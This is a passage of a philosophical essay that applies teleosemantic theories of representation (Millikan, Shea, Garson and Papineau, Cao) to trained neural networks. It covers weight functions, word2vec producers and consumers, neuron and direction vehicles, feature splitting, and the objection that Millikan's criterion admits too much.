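Developers install copies of a finished model on many machines because the original performed well. Those copies plausibly satisfy Millikan's stricter definition of a function, which requires copying. However, developers select the whole model, so this copying gives no reason to assign a function to one part of it rather than another.

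### Learning by trial and error

Training is more like the learning of a single animal than the evolution of a species. Garson and Papineau imagine a rat in a place where red things are edible and blue things are not. One neuron responds to red and another to blue, and each has a synapse onto a third neuron that makes the rat eat. After the rat tries things of both colors and gets food only from the red ones, its brain keeps the synapse from the red neuron and eliminates the one from the blue neuron. Garson and Papineau say that the surviving synapse has the function of causing the rat to feed, because the brain kept it as a result of its doing so.

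The snow connection is like the synapse for red, and the date-stamp connection is like the synapse for blue. If anything, training assigns credit more precisely than the brain does. Garson and Papineau cite research suggesting that dopamine acts as a general signal that strengthens whichever synapses were involved in a rewarding action. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for training networks, computes the gradient of the loss for every parameter at once, as *The New Associationism* (2026) explains.

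Dretske's theory fits the classifier even better. He held that learning recruits an inner state that already carries information about some condition. The animal comes to use the state to control its movements because it carries that information, and the state thereby acquires the function of indicating the condition. In the classifier, h carries information about snow from the start, and training recruits it by raising w. The theory fits deep networks less neatly, because training builds the indicators and recruits them at the same time. A unit may begin as a nearly useless mixture of inputs and become a good indicator only as later layers come to rely on it.

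Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, gives a more general account that places learning alongside evolution. An output is a stabilised function of a system if producing it has contributed in a systematic way to at least one of the following:

- the evolutionary success of systems that produce it;
- the system's disposition to produce it, through learning; or
- the survival of the system itself, if the system is an organism.

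Shea then defines a task function as an output that the system produces robustly in varied circumstances and that is either a stabilised function or something a person designed the system to produce. A trained network meets this definition through learning, so it doesn't need to be alive or have offspring.

In one of Shea's examples, an experiment by Wolpert and Landy, people gained 100 points for touching one circle on a screen, lost 100 for touching another that overlapped it, and learned from the results where to aim. We can explain their aim by the points it earned without explaining why points matter to them. Similarly, we can explain a weight by its effect on the loss without explaining why the engineers chose that loss. Shea also allows that an outcome close to the target can reinforce a disposition, which is how gradients work. Training reinforces a change that raises the probability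 of the right answer from 0.2 to 0.3, even though the model's answer is still probably wrong.

Philosophers disagree about what language models are rewarded for. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) uses Shea's account to argue that pre-training, the stage of predicting the next token, stabilises a disposition to continue text in statistically probable ways. Suppose Poland moved its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and hardly anyone noticed. A model that kept answering "Warsaw" would still be right about what people usually write, even though it would be wrong about Poland. Later training on human preferences is different, because people judge the answers partly by their meaning.

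Goldstein and Levinstein point out that tracking the world can be a means of predicting text. For example, some grasp of physics helps in predicting the words of a physics textbook. A heart's function is to pump blood, and it helps an animal survive by doing so. Similarly, a model as a whole could have the function of predicting tokens while some of its parts have the function of tracking cities or forces, but only if training kept those parts because they tracked such things.

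### Credit to single components

The loss evaluates only the network's final output. One might object that training therefore never tests any component separately, so selection gives a function to the network as a whole but not to its parts.

The gradient is the best answer to this. Suppose that the snow unit is itself the product of trainable weights in an earlier layer. For each photograph, training also calculates how the loss would change if h were slightly higher. The result is

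(σ(w·h) − y) × w,

where y is 1 for a wolf and 0 for a dog. For a snowy wolf with w = 0.5, this is −0.38 × 0.5 ≈ −0.19, so training adjusts the earlier weights to make the unit respond more strongly to photographs like that one. The signal is specific to this unit and this photograph. It also vanishes if w is zero. A unit that nothing later in the network uses gets no push from the loss, however well it happens to detect snow.

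Still, a separate signal for each component does not always give each component a separate function. Suppose the two snow units start with weights w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 0. Because the units are always active together, training changes both weights by the same amount, and they end up near 2.47 and 0.47. The first is about five times the second only because of where they started. Training explains why the weights add up to 2.94, but not how that total is divided between them, so it seems better to assign the function to the pair. Garson and Papineau likewise treat a group of synapses as a unit with one function if learning strengthens them together.

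The features that interpretability researchers study will usually need functions assigned to groups of weights, since a direction in activation space depends on many weights. But the gradient has one number per weight and doesn't show which weights belong together. There may be several equally good ways to divide a network into groups with functions, and these groups may not match the items in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary.

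Shea's account avoids much of this difficulty because it assigns functions to the outputs of the whole system. Internal states get their content from their part in explaining how the system produces those outputs, so training need not have selected each state separately. But identifying representations then depends more on the explanation of how the network operates.

### By-products of training

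Not everything in a trained network is there because it was useful. The snow connection also raises the probability of "wolf" for the 25 snowy dogs. It does so regularly, but training pushed against this effect every time, so the effect is not a function, just as the thumping of the heart is not one.

A weight can also change by chance. Networks usually learn from small batches of examples, and a batch of 20 stamped photographs may happen to show 12 wolves and 8 dogs. Starting from w = 0, the average gradient for the date-stamp unit's weight would then be −0.1, and the weight would rise slightly. Over many batches these changes cancel out. Shea excludes such cases by requiring a systematic explanation of why the effect was beneficial.

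Other weights may barely have moved from their random starting values. Networks generally have many more parameters than their task requires. According to *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation*, this helps gradient descent avoid getting stuck in poor solutions. The spare parameters could be useful for learning without each having a function in the finished network. Researchers can also find features that look interpretable in untrained networks, so looking interpretable is weak evidence that training kept a feature for a purpose.

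By-products are hardest to recognise when they match something in the world. For example, the distances between a language model's states for colour words may match the similarities between the colours. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* points out that the ways people use colour words may also have this structure. The model could be relying on the pattern of word use alone, and its match with the colours would then be a side effect.

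To show that a feature has a function, we need evidence that it helped reduce the loss during training, and that it did so through the effect proposed as its function. Removing the feature from the finished model and measuring how much performance drops gives some evidence. Repeating this on copies of the model saved at different stages of training would be more convincing, because functions of this kind depend on what the feature did during training.

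### From weights to activations

Goldstein and Levinstein apply selection to weights, but they hypothesize that activations are the representations. Weights persist from one input to the next, but an activation occurs only on a single input, so training cannot have selected the activation that a model produces today in response to a new sentence.

The same gap exists in the brain, and Garson and Papineau propose a simple way to close it. Learning keeps a synapse, but the vehicle of the representation is the synapse's activity. The synapse performs its function by becoming active at the right times, so its activity is part of what learning kept it for. We can say the same of the snow unit. Its weights helped reduce the loss by making h equal to 1 on certain photographs, and a new photograph that makes h equal to 1 triggers the same process.

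Millikan's account of derived functions gives the same result. The snow unit's weights plausibly have the function of producing an activation and, by doing so, raising the probability of "wolf". The activation therefore inherits the function of raising that probability, as a chameleon's skin colour inherits the function of camouflage from the mechanism that produces it.

Some activations can have only derived functions. If a user tells a language model a story about a character they have just invented, the model may track that character with a pattern of activity that never occurred in training. Any function this pattern has must come from a more general function of the weights, perhaps tracking whoever a passage is about.

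Shea describes two cases that suggest different answers about how specific the derived function would be. Infants plausibly have an evolved mechanism for learning to recognise people by their faces. When that mechanism learns one person's face, the result has the specific function of tracking that person. Classical conditioning links any stimulus to any other that regularly follows it. It has only the vague function of picking up useful patterns, so what it produces has a vague function too, at least until feedback on behaviour sharpens it. The pattern for Velda has a definite function only if the model's weights are more like the infant's mechanism than like conditioning. Interpretability research can help determine this by showing whether the same weights keep track of characters across many different stories.

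### What the designers wanted

A rival explanation is that artificial systems get their functions from the people who make them. A corkscrew is for opening bottles because someone made it for that. Cappelen and Dever consider a fictional system, SmartCredit, that learns from millions of old cases to assign credit scores. They list three possible sources for its functions: its designers' intentions, something that plays the role of survival for the system itself, and the goals of the people and the system taken together. They do not choose among the three, but they suggest that the right choice is whichever would give the people interpreting the system the most knowledge.

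Design can give a system functions that selection has not. Shea imagines a robot built to find a power source and use the energy to blow itself up. No robot would learn or evolve to do that by surviving, but a designer could make it the robot's function. Shea therefore counts design as a source of task functions. He then sets it aside because a designer's intentions are already about something, so a theory that relied on them could not explain where aboutness comes from.

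A more practical problem is that engineers do not usually intend anything about individual features. They intend a language model to predict text or help its users, but they may not even know that item 31,164,353 exists. The snow unit is a harder case, because the engineers wanted a classifier that recognises wolves and would probably have removed the unit if they had noticed it. Their intentions explain why the network was trained and what the loss rewarded, but not why this unit, rather than the one for date stamps, came to control the output.

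Someone could reply that the products of training have derived functions because engineers designed the training procedure. The weights would then have the function of reducing the loss, since the procedure is meant to make them do that. Garson and Papineau answer a similar suggestion about animals, whose learning mechanisms evolved, with the case of addiction. Alcohol and cocaine release dopamine without providing any of the benefits that dopamine normally signals, and the brain then strengthens whatever behaviour led to the drug. It seems natural to say that this behaviour has the function of getting the drug, although the mechanism did not evolve to produce such behaviour.

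If that is right, selection can create functions that go against the design of the system doing the selecting. Training can do the same when the loss rewards something the engineers did not want. Those who find the addiction case unconvincing can still accept that weights have functions, but they will say these derive from the engineers, much as the functions of the engineers' own learning derive from evolution. The forum post *Teleosemantics & Swampman* describes this as a chain in which evolution optimised people, people optimised gradient descent, and gradient descent optimised the language model. Where the chain begins matters for explaining aboutness in general, but the language model can have functions either way.

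### Whether selection presupposes an organised system

In *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, Wu (2026) argues that teleosemantics cannot explain how a system first comes to have representations. Wu accepts that natural selection involves no representation, but argues that selection can give a state content only if the system already has an organised way of using that state as a guide, so the theory starts with a system that already represents. Wu raises the same objection to Dretske, whose learning period requires a system already equipped to learn from its indicators. If we explain an animal's organisation by its evolution, we still have to explain how its ancestors got theirs.

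The charge seems weaker for a network than for an animal, because we can watch the network's organisation appear during training. Nothing in the classifier uses the snow unit when w is zero, but the output depends on it by the end of training. We can describe how this happens in terms of photographs, labels and arithmetic, without saying that h is about anything. The engineers supplied the wiring and the loss beforehand, but a connection that multiplies a signal by zero is not yet using that signal to represent something. On Millikan's criterion, the producer and the consumer can also acquire their functions together, so neither has to work before the other does.

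Wu could reply that the classifier has acquired only a statistical encoding, a state tuned to regularities in its data. Wu is concerned with a richer kind of representation. A state of this kind stands for something, the system uses it in a way that is sensitive to what it stands for, and it can be wrong by the system's own standards and not just an observer's. The snow unit may well not meet these conditions. But Wu says they are not required for every kind of representation, so the reply is not an objection to Millikan's less demanding criterion.

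Wu treats language models as a test case and does not claim to prove that they lack the richer kind. Wu's evidence includes studies from 2023 and 2024 in which models did worse when familiar wording or common associations no longer led to the right answer. Those models were much weaker than current ones, so the studies provide little evidence about what training can now produce.

### Networks without a history

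If functions come from history, two physically identical things can have different functions, as a living person and Millikan's accidental double do. Philosophers call such a double Swampman, after a 1987 story by Donald Davidson about a creature that forms by chance in a swamp. According to most teleosemantic theories, Swampman's thoughts are about nothing, at least at first.

The equivalent for networks is a random number generator that happens to produce exactly the weights of a trained model. The two models would give the same answers, and every experiment on their activations would have the same result, but only the trained model's weights would have functions. The weights in a copy of the trained model's file would also have functions, since they would be there because of the original's success.

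The chance of such a match is negligible for a large model, but not for the wolf classifier, whose weight w could easily start near 2.94. Individual photographs would then push w up or down during training, but whenever it strayed, the average push would bring it back. On Garson and Papineau's account, the weight would gain a function because its effects would explain why it persisted, even though it ended up exactly where it began. *Teleosemantics & Swampman* similarly suggests that Swampman's thoughts might acquire meaning as his brain adjusts them to his surroundings. Anyone who thinks that functions depend on history should expect that a weight can gain one without ending up at a different value.

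The same post considers a definition that ignores history, on which something is optimised if it has the structure we would expect of an optimised thing. Swampman and the chance network would then qualify, but so might a patch of gas whose atoms briefly spelled out "1+1=2". Papineau instead keeps the history requirement. He argues that imaginary cases like Swampman do not refute teleosemantics, just as an imaginary substance that behaves like water does not refute the theory that water is H₂O. Millikan's comparison of functions with acids is similar. Keeping the requirement seems reasonable for large networks, since all those in use have a training history.

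Some philosophers have tried to define functions without history. Timothy Schroeder defines them by what a system is disposed to regulate, and Bence Nanay by what would contribute to an organism's fitness. Hundertmark (2023), in *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics*, argues that all such theories face a dilemma. If the relevant dispositions depend on the system's actual circumstances, states lose their content too easily. For example, a blindfold stops the visual system from correcting its mistakes, but a blindfolded person can still have visual images. If the dispositions depend instead on what would happen in standard conditions, the theory must specify which conditions are standard. Hundertmark thinks the natural answer is the conditions that design or selection fitted the system for, which would make functions depend on history again.

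The same dilemma arises for the wolf classifier. Suppose the snow connection has the function of reducing the loss because it would reduce the loss now. If someone uses the classifier at a ski resort full of dogs, the connection increases the loss and so loses its function, although nothing in the network has changed. We could specify that the photographs must be of the usual kind, but the obvious way to say which kind is usual is to point to the photographs used in training.

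According to Hundertmark, a defender could accept that a state can gain or lose content as circumstances change, look for a standard that does not depend on history, or base functions on what things of a certain type do instead of on the individual's dispositions. The last reply is the most promising, but in Hundertmark's view it still has trouble with cases like Swampman. Shea prefers history for the further reason that almost any output would be beneficial in some circumstances, so functions that depend on what would happen are too easy to come by. A benefit that has not happened yet also cannot explain why a system behaves as it does.

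Rama thinks the appeal to history is a mistake, at least as most teleosemanticists make it. Biologists use the term "phylogeny fallacy" for using a population's evolution to explain how an individual develops or works. Rama argues that whether a system has representations is a question about the individual as it is now. Natural selection shaped both human hands and human beliefs, so it cannot explain why beliefs are representational and hands are not. Since Swampman has all our present properties, a theory that denies him representations does not explain ours by anything present in us.

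The example of the hand is not a strong objection to Millikan, because a history of selection is only part of her criterion. Studying how hands work shows that they do not stand between a producer and a consumer in the way she requires. Rama is right, however, that a function adds nothing to the causes operating at the moment. The weight of 2.94 has the same effect on the next photograph whether it came from training or from chance.

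Rama's charge is also aimed at explanations that appeal to populations, whereas training happens to an individual network. The gradients explain, step by step, how a particular weight got its present value. Rama proposes replacing selection in populations with what biologists call lineage explanations, which trace a history through the mechanisms that produced each stage. A full record of a training run would come close to being a lineage explanation. It would also answer another common complaint about historical functions, reported by Hundertmark, that nobody knows the relevant history. Developers can keep the data, the loss and the intermediate weights, whereas we can only infer what a frog's ancestors ate.

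## What produces and consumes a representation inside a network

Millikan's criterion requires more than weights that have functions. A state must also have a producer and a consumer that selection, learning or design has fitted to each other. These are easy to identify in a hive, where one bee dances and other bees use the dance to find food. They are harder to identify in a neural network, because almost every layer both consumes states from earlier layers and produces states for later ones.

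The same component of a network can consume one representation and produce another, as a court interpreter consumes a witness's sentences in Polish and produces sentences in English for the jury. It is harder to say where the consumer of a particular state begins and ends. The producer is whatever earlier weights compute the state, and it matters less because, on Millikan's theory, content depends mainly on the consumer.

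### Three candidates for the consumer

The consumer of a representation can be the next layer, but it doesn't have to be. In the wolf classifier, the consumer is the final step, where the weight w and the rule that turns w·h into a probability use the snow unit's activation. Training adjusted w to suit that activation. In a language model, every later layer takes the residual stream as input, so layer 5 might add something that has no effect until layer 20. In that case layer 6 isn't the consumer, even though it comes next. Training also has no separate standard of success for each layer. The loss depends on the final output, so to explain why layer 20's response was useful, we have to follow its effects to the end.

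It seems better to count only some of the later weights as a state's consumer than to count the whole of the network after it. These are the weights whose results depend on the state and which training adjusted to use it. The whole later network does have a clear job, because its output determines the loss, but a few hundred features may be active on one token, and they would all have the same consumer with the same job. The weights that make up a narrower consumer may be scattered over several layers. A state may also have several such consumers, as residents and a sprinkler system can both respond to one smoke alarm.

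People and other programs are consumers of a network's output because they use it, but they do not normally receive the network's internal states. A researcher who reads a hidden activation is like a forester who counts tree rings, because neither the network nor the researcher adapted to the other.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) used single neurons in language models as detectors of harmful text. They generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A company might install such a detector, keep it because it works, and choose later models partly for how well their neurons suit it. The detector would then be a second consumer of those neurons' activity, with a different function from the first.

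### Cao's test for receivers

In 2012, the philosopher Rosa Cao proposed a stricter test with neurons in mind, which neuroscientists often describe as sending one another messages. Cao argued that a signal has meaning for a receiver only if the receiver is competent, meaning that it can use the signals to get rewards from its environment, and has some flexibility in how it responds to them. A bee that follows a dance easily meets both requirements, because the flight can bring in nectar and the bee could instead have gone back to a patch of flowers it already knew.

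A single neuron is a poor candidate for a receiver, because it doesn't interact with the outside world and its chemistry largely determines how it responds to each input. Cao concluded that signals between single neurons are meaningful only in a weak sense, if at all. On this view, representing the outside world requires a receiver on the scale of the whole organism.

An artificial unit in a finished network is no better as a receiver. Its weights no longer change, so the same inputs always give the same activation, and it gains nothing from any response. The answer is less clear during training, which changes how strongly the classifier's output unit responds to snow. The output unit is flexible if flexibility means that a receiver could have come to respond differently, but not if the receiver must be able to respond differently now. On either reading, competence is harder to attribute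 to a single unit of a deep network, because the loss depends on thousands of units together.

The later part of a network, taken as a whole, is a much better candidate for the consumer of a representation. When the Golden Gate Bridge feature is active, Claude may give directions, translate a sentence or write a poem, depending on what else is active. Good outputs also brought something like a reward in training, especially when people rated the answers.

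A follower of Millikan can reject Cao's test, because Millikan counts the valve of a steam engine as a consumer even though it has only one response to each height of the governor's arms. Cao and Millikan disagree about whether a consumer needs anything beyond the right function. But even someone who sides with Millikan has reason to look past the next unit, because a unit's function depends on what later units do.

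### Producer and consumer in word2vec

Word2vec, which Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues introduced in 2013, is a useful starting point because the network is so small that the next layer is also the rest of the network. It turns each word in a vocabulary into an embedding, a list of perhaps 300 numbers. In a talk called *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, Mallory (2023) proposed starting with word2vec when applying teleosemantics to language models, because it lacks the extra machinery of later systems.

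Word2vec relies on the distributional hypothesis, the idea that words with similar meanings tend to occur in similar contexts. Gastaldi (2021) points out in *Why Can Computers Understand Natural Language* that this idea grew out of structuralist linguistics, which is much older than neural networks.

In the version of word2vec called skip-gram, the network takes one word from a text and predicts the words near it. If the text is w₁, w₂, …, w_T and the network predicts up to m words on each side, training tries to maximize

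(1/T) Σₜ Σⱼ log p(wₜ₊ⱼ | wₜ), where j runs from −m to m, leaving out 0.

Each word has two vectors. The vector v is for the word when it is the one in the middle, and the vector u is for the word when it is a possible neighbour. The probability that the word o appears near the word c is

p(o | c) = exp(u_o · v_c) / Σ_w exp(u_w · v_c),

where the dot means multiplying the matching entries of two vectors and adding up the results. The sum on the bottom runs over the whole vocabulary. This is slow to compute, so programs usually use a cheaper approximation. After training, people generally keep the v vectors as the embeddings and throw the u vectors away.

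Suppose the only possible neighbours are "drink" and "drive", with u vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). Real training adjusts these too, but holding them still keeps the arithmetic short. Let the v vector for "coffee" start at (0, 0), so that each neighbour has a probability of 0.5. The first example in the text has "coffee" next to "drink". The gradient of log p for this example is the u vector of the actual neighbour minus the average u vector that the network predicted:

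(1, 0) − (0.5, 0.5) = (0.5, −0.5).

With a step size of 0.1, the vector for "coffee" moves to (0.05, −0.05), and the probability of "drink" rises to about 0.525. If nine in ten of the neighbours of "coffee" are "drink", the vector settles near (1.1, −1.1), because the odds of "drink" over "drive" are then e²·², or about 9 to 1. If "tea" has the same proportions of neighbours, its vector ends up at the same point, even if "tea" and "coffee" never appear together. The vector for "van", with the proportions reversed, ends up near (−1.1, 1.1).

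The producer here is the table that supplies a v vector for each input word. The consumer is the set of u vectors, together with the formula that turns dot products into probabilities. Real training adjusts the two sets of vectors to fit each other, so neither set would be useful if paired with a different one.

### What word embeddings represent

According to Mallory, in *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* (2026), embeddings are pushmi-pullyu representations, and each one describes the kind of context its word appears in. In the example, the vector (1.1, −1.1) helped the consumer predict well because nine in ten of the neighbours of "coffee" were "drink". This explanation doesn't require any facts about coffee itself, although such facts are among the reasons people write as they do. Whether larger language models represent more than text is a separate question.

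The vector plausibly has a directive side too. Its function is to make the consumer give "drink" a high probability, and the consumer can respond to it in only one way. Word2vec has no separate goals to combine with its embeddings, so it is closer to the chick that runs when the hen calls than to a person with a belief about an umbrella.

An embedding can also be wrong. After one step of training, the vector for "coffee" corresponds to "drink" making up 52.5 per cent of its neighbours, when the true figure is 90 per cent. Even at the end of training, 300 numbers per word cannot exactly match the neighbours of every word in a large vocabulary. It is more natural to treat embeddings as more or less accurate than to call nearly all of them false, and the same goes for bee dances, which are never exact either.

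Whether the embedding is accurate depends on which text it is supposed to describe. Suppose "drink" makes up nine in ten of the neighbours of "coffee" in the training text but only seven in ten in English generally. The consumer's success in training depended on the first figure, so by Millikan's standard the embedding seems accurate. An engineer who wanted a guide to English would say it was wrong. Which verdict is correct depends on how far a designer's intentions settle an artefact's function, a debate that Mallory took up in the 2023 talk.

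Throwing away the u vectors removes the original consumer. On a historical theory, the embeddings still keep their content, just as a bee's dance in an empty hive still represents a place. When engineers then put the embeddings into a search engine, the search engine becomes a new consumer. It may succeed because people looking for "coffee shops" are often happy to find tea rooms, which is not a fact about neighbouring words. If people go on copying the embeddings because they work in search engines, the same vector could have one content from its training and another from its later use.

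Mallory also distinguishes the content of an embedding from the contents of its features. In the example, the vector for "coffee" represents how often "coffee" appears near each neighbour. The direction from (0, 0) towards (1, −1) is a feature that several words share. It corresponds to being found near "drink" rather than "drive", without being about any particular word. The embedding is a little like the sentence "coffee is bitter", and the feature is like the predicate "is bitter", so a feature by itself is neither true nor false.

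Mallory argues further that embeddings satisfy Millikan's requirement that differences among representations match differences among what they represent. Adding (0.35, −0.35) to any vector in the example roughly doubles the odds of "drink" over "drive". It takes "coffee" from 9 to 1 to about 18 to 1, and "van" from 1 to 9 to about 2 to 9. One change to the vehicle always makes the same kind of change to the content. In real embeddings, the best-known case is that the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lies close to the vector for "queen". This works to the extent that the contexts of "king" differ from those of "man" in the way that the contexts of "queen" differ from those of "woman". (The usual test leaves out the three words in the question, since the nearest vector is often still "king".)

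No step in word2vec subtracts "man" from "king", though; people do that afterwards. Mallory's *Formats of representation in large language models*, a post on another paper, holds that a relation between two vehicles represents a relation between two things only if some operation exploits it. Word2vec compares v vectors with u vectors, but never the v vectors for "coffee" and "tea" with each other. The short distance between those two therefore fails this test inside word2vec, though it could pass inside a search engine that measures it. Millikan's requirement is unaffected, because it concerns the rule connecting vectors with contexts, which can hold even if nothing compares one vector with another.

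Language models compare their activations with one another. A model's attention heads control how much information passes between tokens by taking dot products of vectors computed from those tokens. Mallory concludes that a language model has more than one kind of vehicle for content: directions, and the distances between activations that attention heads make usable. Mallory also distinguishes both from any content the network stores in its weights.

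### Neurons, clusters and directions

The same problem about vehicles arises for brains. Mace, in *On Vehicle Indeterminacy in Memory Neuroscience*, complains that neuroscientists define vehicles loosely, as neurons, spikes, chemical processes or other patterns. A consumer-based theory helps somewhat, because the vehicle should be something that makes a difference to the consumer.

That rules out the separate numbers in a word2vec embedding. If we rotate every v and u vector by the same angle, all the dot products stay the same, and so do all the predictions. Rotating the example by 45 degrees moves "coffee" from (1.1, −1.1) to about (1.56, 0), so one number now holds the information that was spread across two. The loss is the same for both arrangements, so it could not have led training to favor either one.

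The hidden layers of most networks apply a rule to each neuron separately, so the arithmetic singles out individual neurons in a way that it does not single out the numbers in an embedding. Suppose two neurons have sums of 1 and −1, and the rule replaces negative numbers with zero, giving (1, 0). If we first rotate the sums by 45 degrees, they become (1.41, 0), the rule changes nothing, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead. This makes it reasonable to count neurons as vehicles, but a consumer may still respond only to a combination of them.

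Shea (2003), in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, argued against treating single neurons as representations. A description of what activates one neuron is often a long list joined by "or". If the content of an activation pattern is built from the contents of its neurons, adding or removing a neuron changes the content of every pattern. Two networks that learn the same task will rarely have matching neurons, so we cannot use the neurons to explain why both succeed.

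Shea proposed that the representations are clusters instead. Each input produces a point in the space of a layer's possible activations, and after training these points often form clusters. One of Shea's examples is NETtalk, a 1987 network that learned to turn written English into speech sounds. Its designers found that the hidden layer had grouped its inputs into vowels and consonants, although training had only required the network to produce individual sounds. Points in the same cluster are similar inputs to the next layer, which gives the cluster a role in the network's operation. The cluster can also help explain why the network does well on new words. A new word may produce a point in an existing cluster, and if the word has the property that mattered in training, the same later steps will give the right answer.

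Shea (2021), in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, still locates representations in patterns across a layer, since the network's task is to turn one such pattern into another. This works well for a network that sorts each input into one of a few groups, but less well when many properties vary independently. Twenty properties that can each be present or absent give over a million combinations, and most combinations will have far too few examples to form their own clusters. Twenty directions can encode the same combinations, and a later weight can respond to one direction regardless of the others. Directions therefore seem the better choice for a language model, though some of its states may still form clusters.

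### Feature splitting

If directions are the vehicles of representation, we need to know which ones. The directions a sparse autoencoder finds depend on its size. For example, one feature for San Francisco in a small dictionary becomes eleven in a large one. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* (2023) compared the number of features to a "knob" for viewing a model in coarser or finer detail.

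The splitting follows from how researchers train the dictionaries. Suppose a model has one activation vector for San Francisco as a tourist destination and another for San Francisco as the home of a football team, both of length 1, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8. A dictionary with one item for both does best with a direction halfway between them, which leaves a squared error of (1 − 0.8)/2 = 0.1 each time. A dictionary with two items can remove this error and still have only one item active at a time. So a dictionary with spare items will usually split the item, whether or not the model uses the difference.

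Many researchers treat splitting as a sign that they haven't found the true decomposition yet. Williams and colleagues doubt that there is one, and compare the situation to biology. Biologists study ecosystems, organs, cells and molecules, and choose among these levels according to their goals, without thinking that only one of them contains the real mechanisms.

A teleosemanticist can accept several levels without making vehicles depend on researchers' goals. Suppose some later weights respond to what the two San Francisco directions have in common and help the model complete "San Francisco, California". Other weights respond to the difference and help it choose between "hotels" and "touchdown". If training shaped both sets of weights to do this, the general direction and the specific ones are all vehicles, with different consumers. If no later weights responded to the difference, the split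 into two directions would be a product of the dictionary's size. Experiments that change one direction and measure the effects later in the network can distinguish these cases, at least roughly, but they cannot directly show whether training kept the weights because of those effects.

### The return to single neurons

In late 2026, several researchers argued that the field had given up on neurons too soon. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata estimated that about 90 per cent of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Another 7 per cent or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. Cammarata says these figures depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation we include.

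Cammarata also withdrew a piece of evidence for superposition found with Chris Olah in 2019. In the image network InceptionV1, a car feature seemed to be spread across several neurons for dogs. They inferred that the network was storing the car feature in those neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination. If so, the combination has no consumer, and on Millikan's criterion it does not represent a car, however well it correlates with cars.

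The essay also gives evidence about training, which matters if functions depend on history. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Its later uses look unrelated to the first unless we know how the neuron developed. Cammarata also finds that a small image network may have one neuron for cars, while a larger one has neurons for particular kinds of car. This resembles feature splitting, but here the division came from training the network itself, so there is a better case for giving each of the finer neurons its own function.

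Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the writer of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it makes the model more likely to write "John". Describing the neuron by its causes would give it two unrelated jobs, whereas a consumer-based theory would favour describing it by this single effect. Across the cases they sampled, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

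They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though these generally represent concepts related to the fact. So single neurons may be vehicles for simple contents, while the vehicle for a whole fact is a group of neurons.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) removed the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in the tested neurons on each pass through Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to see how much weaker activations matter. The loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. Most neurons had a single or dominant role, but some had several. For these, the role depends partly on which other neurons are active, so a single neuron may be too small to be the vehicle of the representation.

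That result comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports measurements of 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model had to keep for each token fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it still needed about twenty times as many per token. A larger model may therefore be harder to explain even if each neuron is easy to describe, because more neurons contribute to each prediction.

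In the models that Shone and Dunlap studied, each neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. Later layers receive only the running total. If we switched off the "John" neuron and added the same vector by hand, every later layer would do the same thing as before. So for those layers, the vehicle is activity along a direction in the residual stream, and the neuron helps produce it.

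## The objection that the criterion admits too much

Millikan's criterion is so easy to meet that it counts the arms of a steam-engine governor as representations, along with internal states of very simple living things such as certain bacteria and the Venus flytrap. The bacteria contain magnetosomes, magnetic organelles that line up with the Earth's field and so lead the bacteria down to the oxygen-poor water they need. The flytrap closes when an insect touches the hairs inside its leaves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that Millikan's theory arguably makes every living being a representational system.

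Liberal representationalism is the view that many of these simple states are representations. Artiga (2016), in *Liberal Representationalism*, defends this view for what philosophers often call detectors, which are states that a specific cue triggers and that lead to a specific response. For example, the sight of a rival's red belly triggers a state in a male stickleback's brain, and that state triggers an attack. Scientists often call detectors representations. Artiga quotes a vision textbook that describes the activity of the eye's receptors as the first representation of optical information in the visual system. The philosopher Tyler Burge, the best-known critic of the liberal view, denies that the retina's response to light represents anything.

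The objection matters beyond how we use the word "representation". Lee explains in *What is cognitive about plant cognition* that one reason to doubt that plants have cognition is that they seem to lack representations. Many network features also look like detectors, so an argument that excludes bacteria may exclude these features too.

### The exclusion argument

Burge's objection, which he published in 2010, had forerunners. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Teleological Theories of Mental Content* mention Kim Sterelny's 1995 criticism of Millikan and a 2007 book by William Ramsey. Artiga sets out the reasoning that these critics share, roughly as follows:

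1. A state is a representation only if calling it one has some explanatory value.
2. We can explain detectors completely without mentioning representation, by citing causes, reliable correlations and biological functions.
3. If we can explain something completely without mentioning representation, then calling it a representation has no explanatory value.
4. So detectors are not representations.

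Nearly everyone in the debate accepts the first premise. We attribute beliefs to people because beliefs explain what people do, and we would have no reason to posit a representation that explained nothing. The magnetosome illustrates the second premise. Michael Rescorla, who sides with Burge, points out that biochemistry explains how the bacterium steers, and that we learn nothing more by calling the magnetosome "inaccurate" when it leads the bacterium to the wrong place. Teleosemanticists also have to accept the second premise, because they hold that facts about representation consist in facts of other kinds.

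To support the third premise, Artiga imagines explaining why it rained over Paris last Monday. Once we have fully described the clouds, winds and pressure, saying that God wanted it to rain adds nothing to the explanation.

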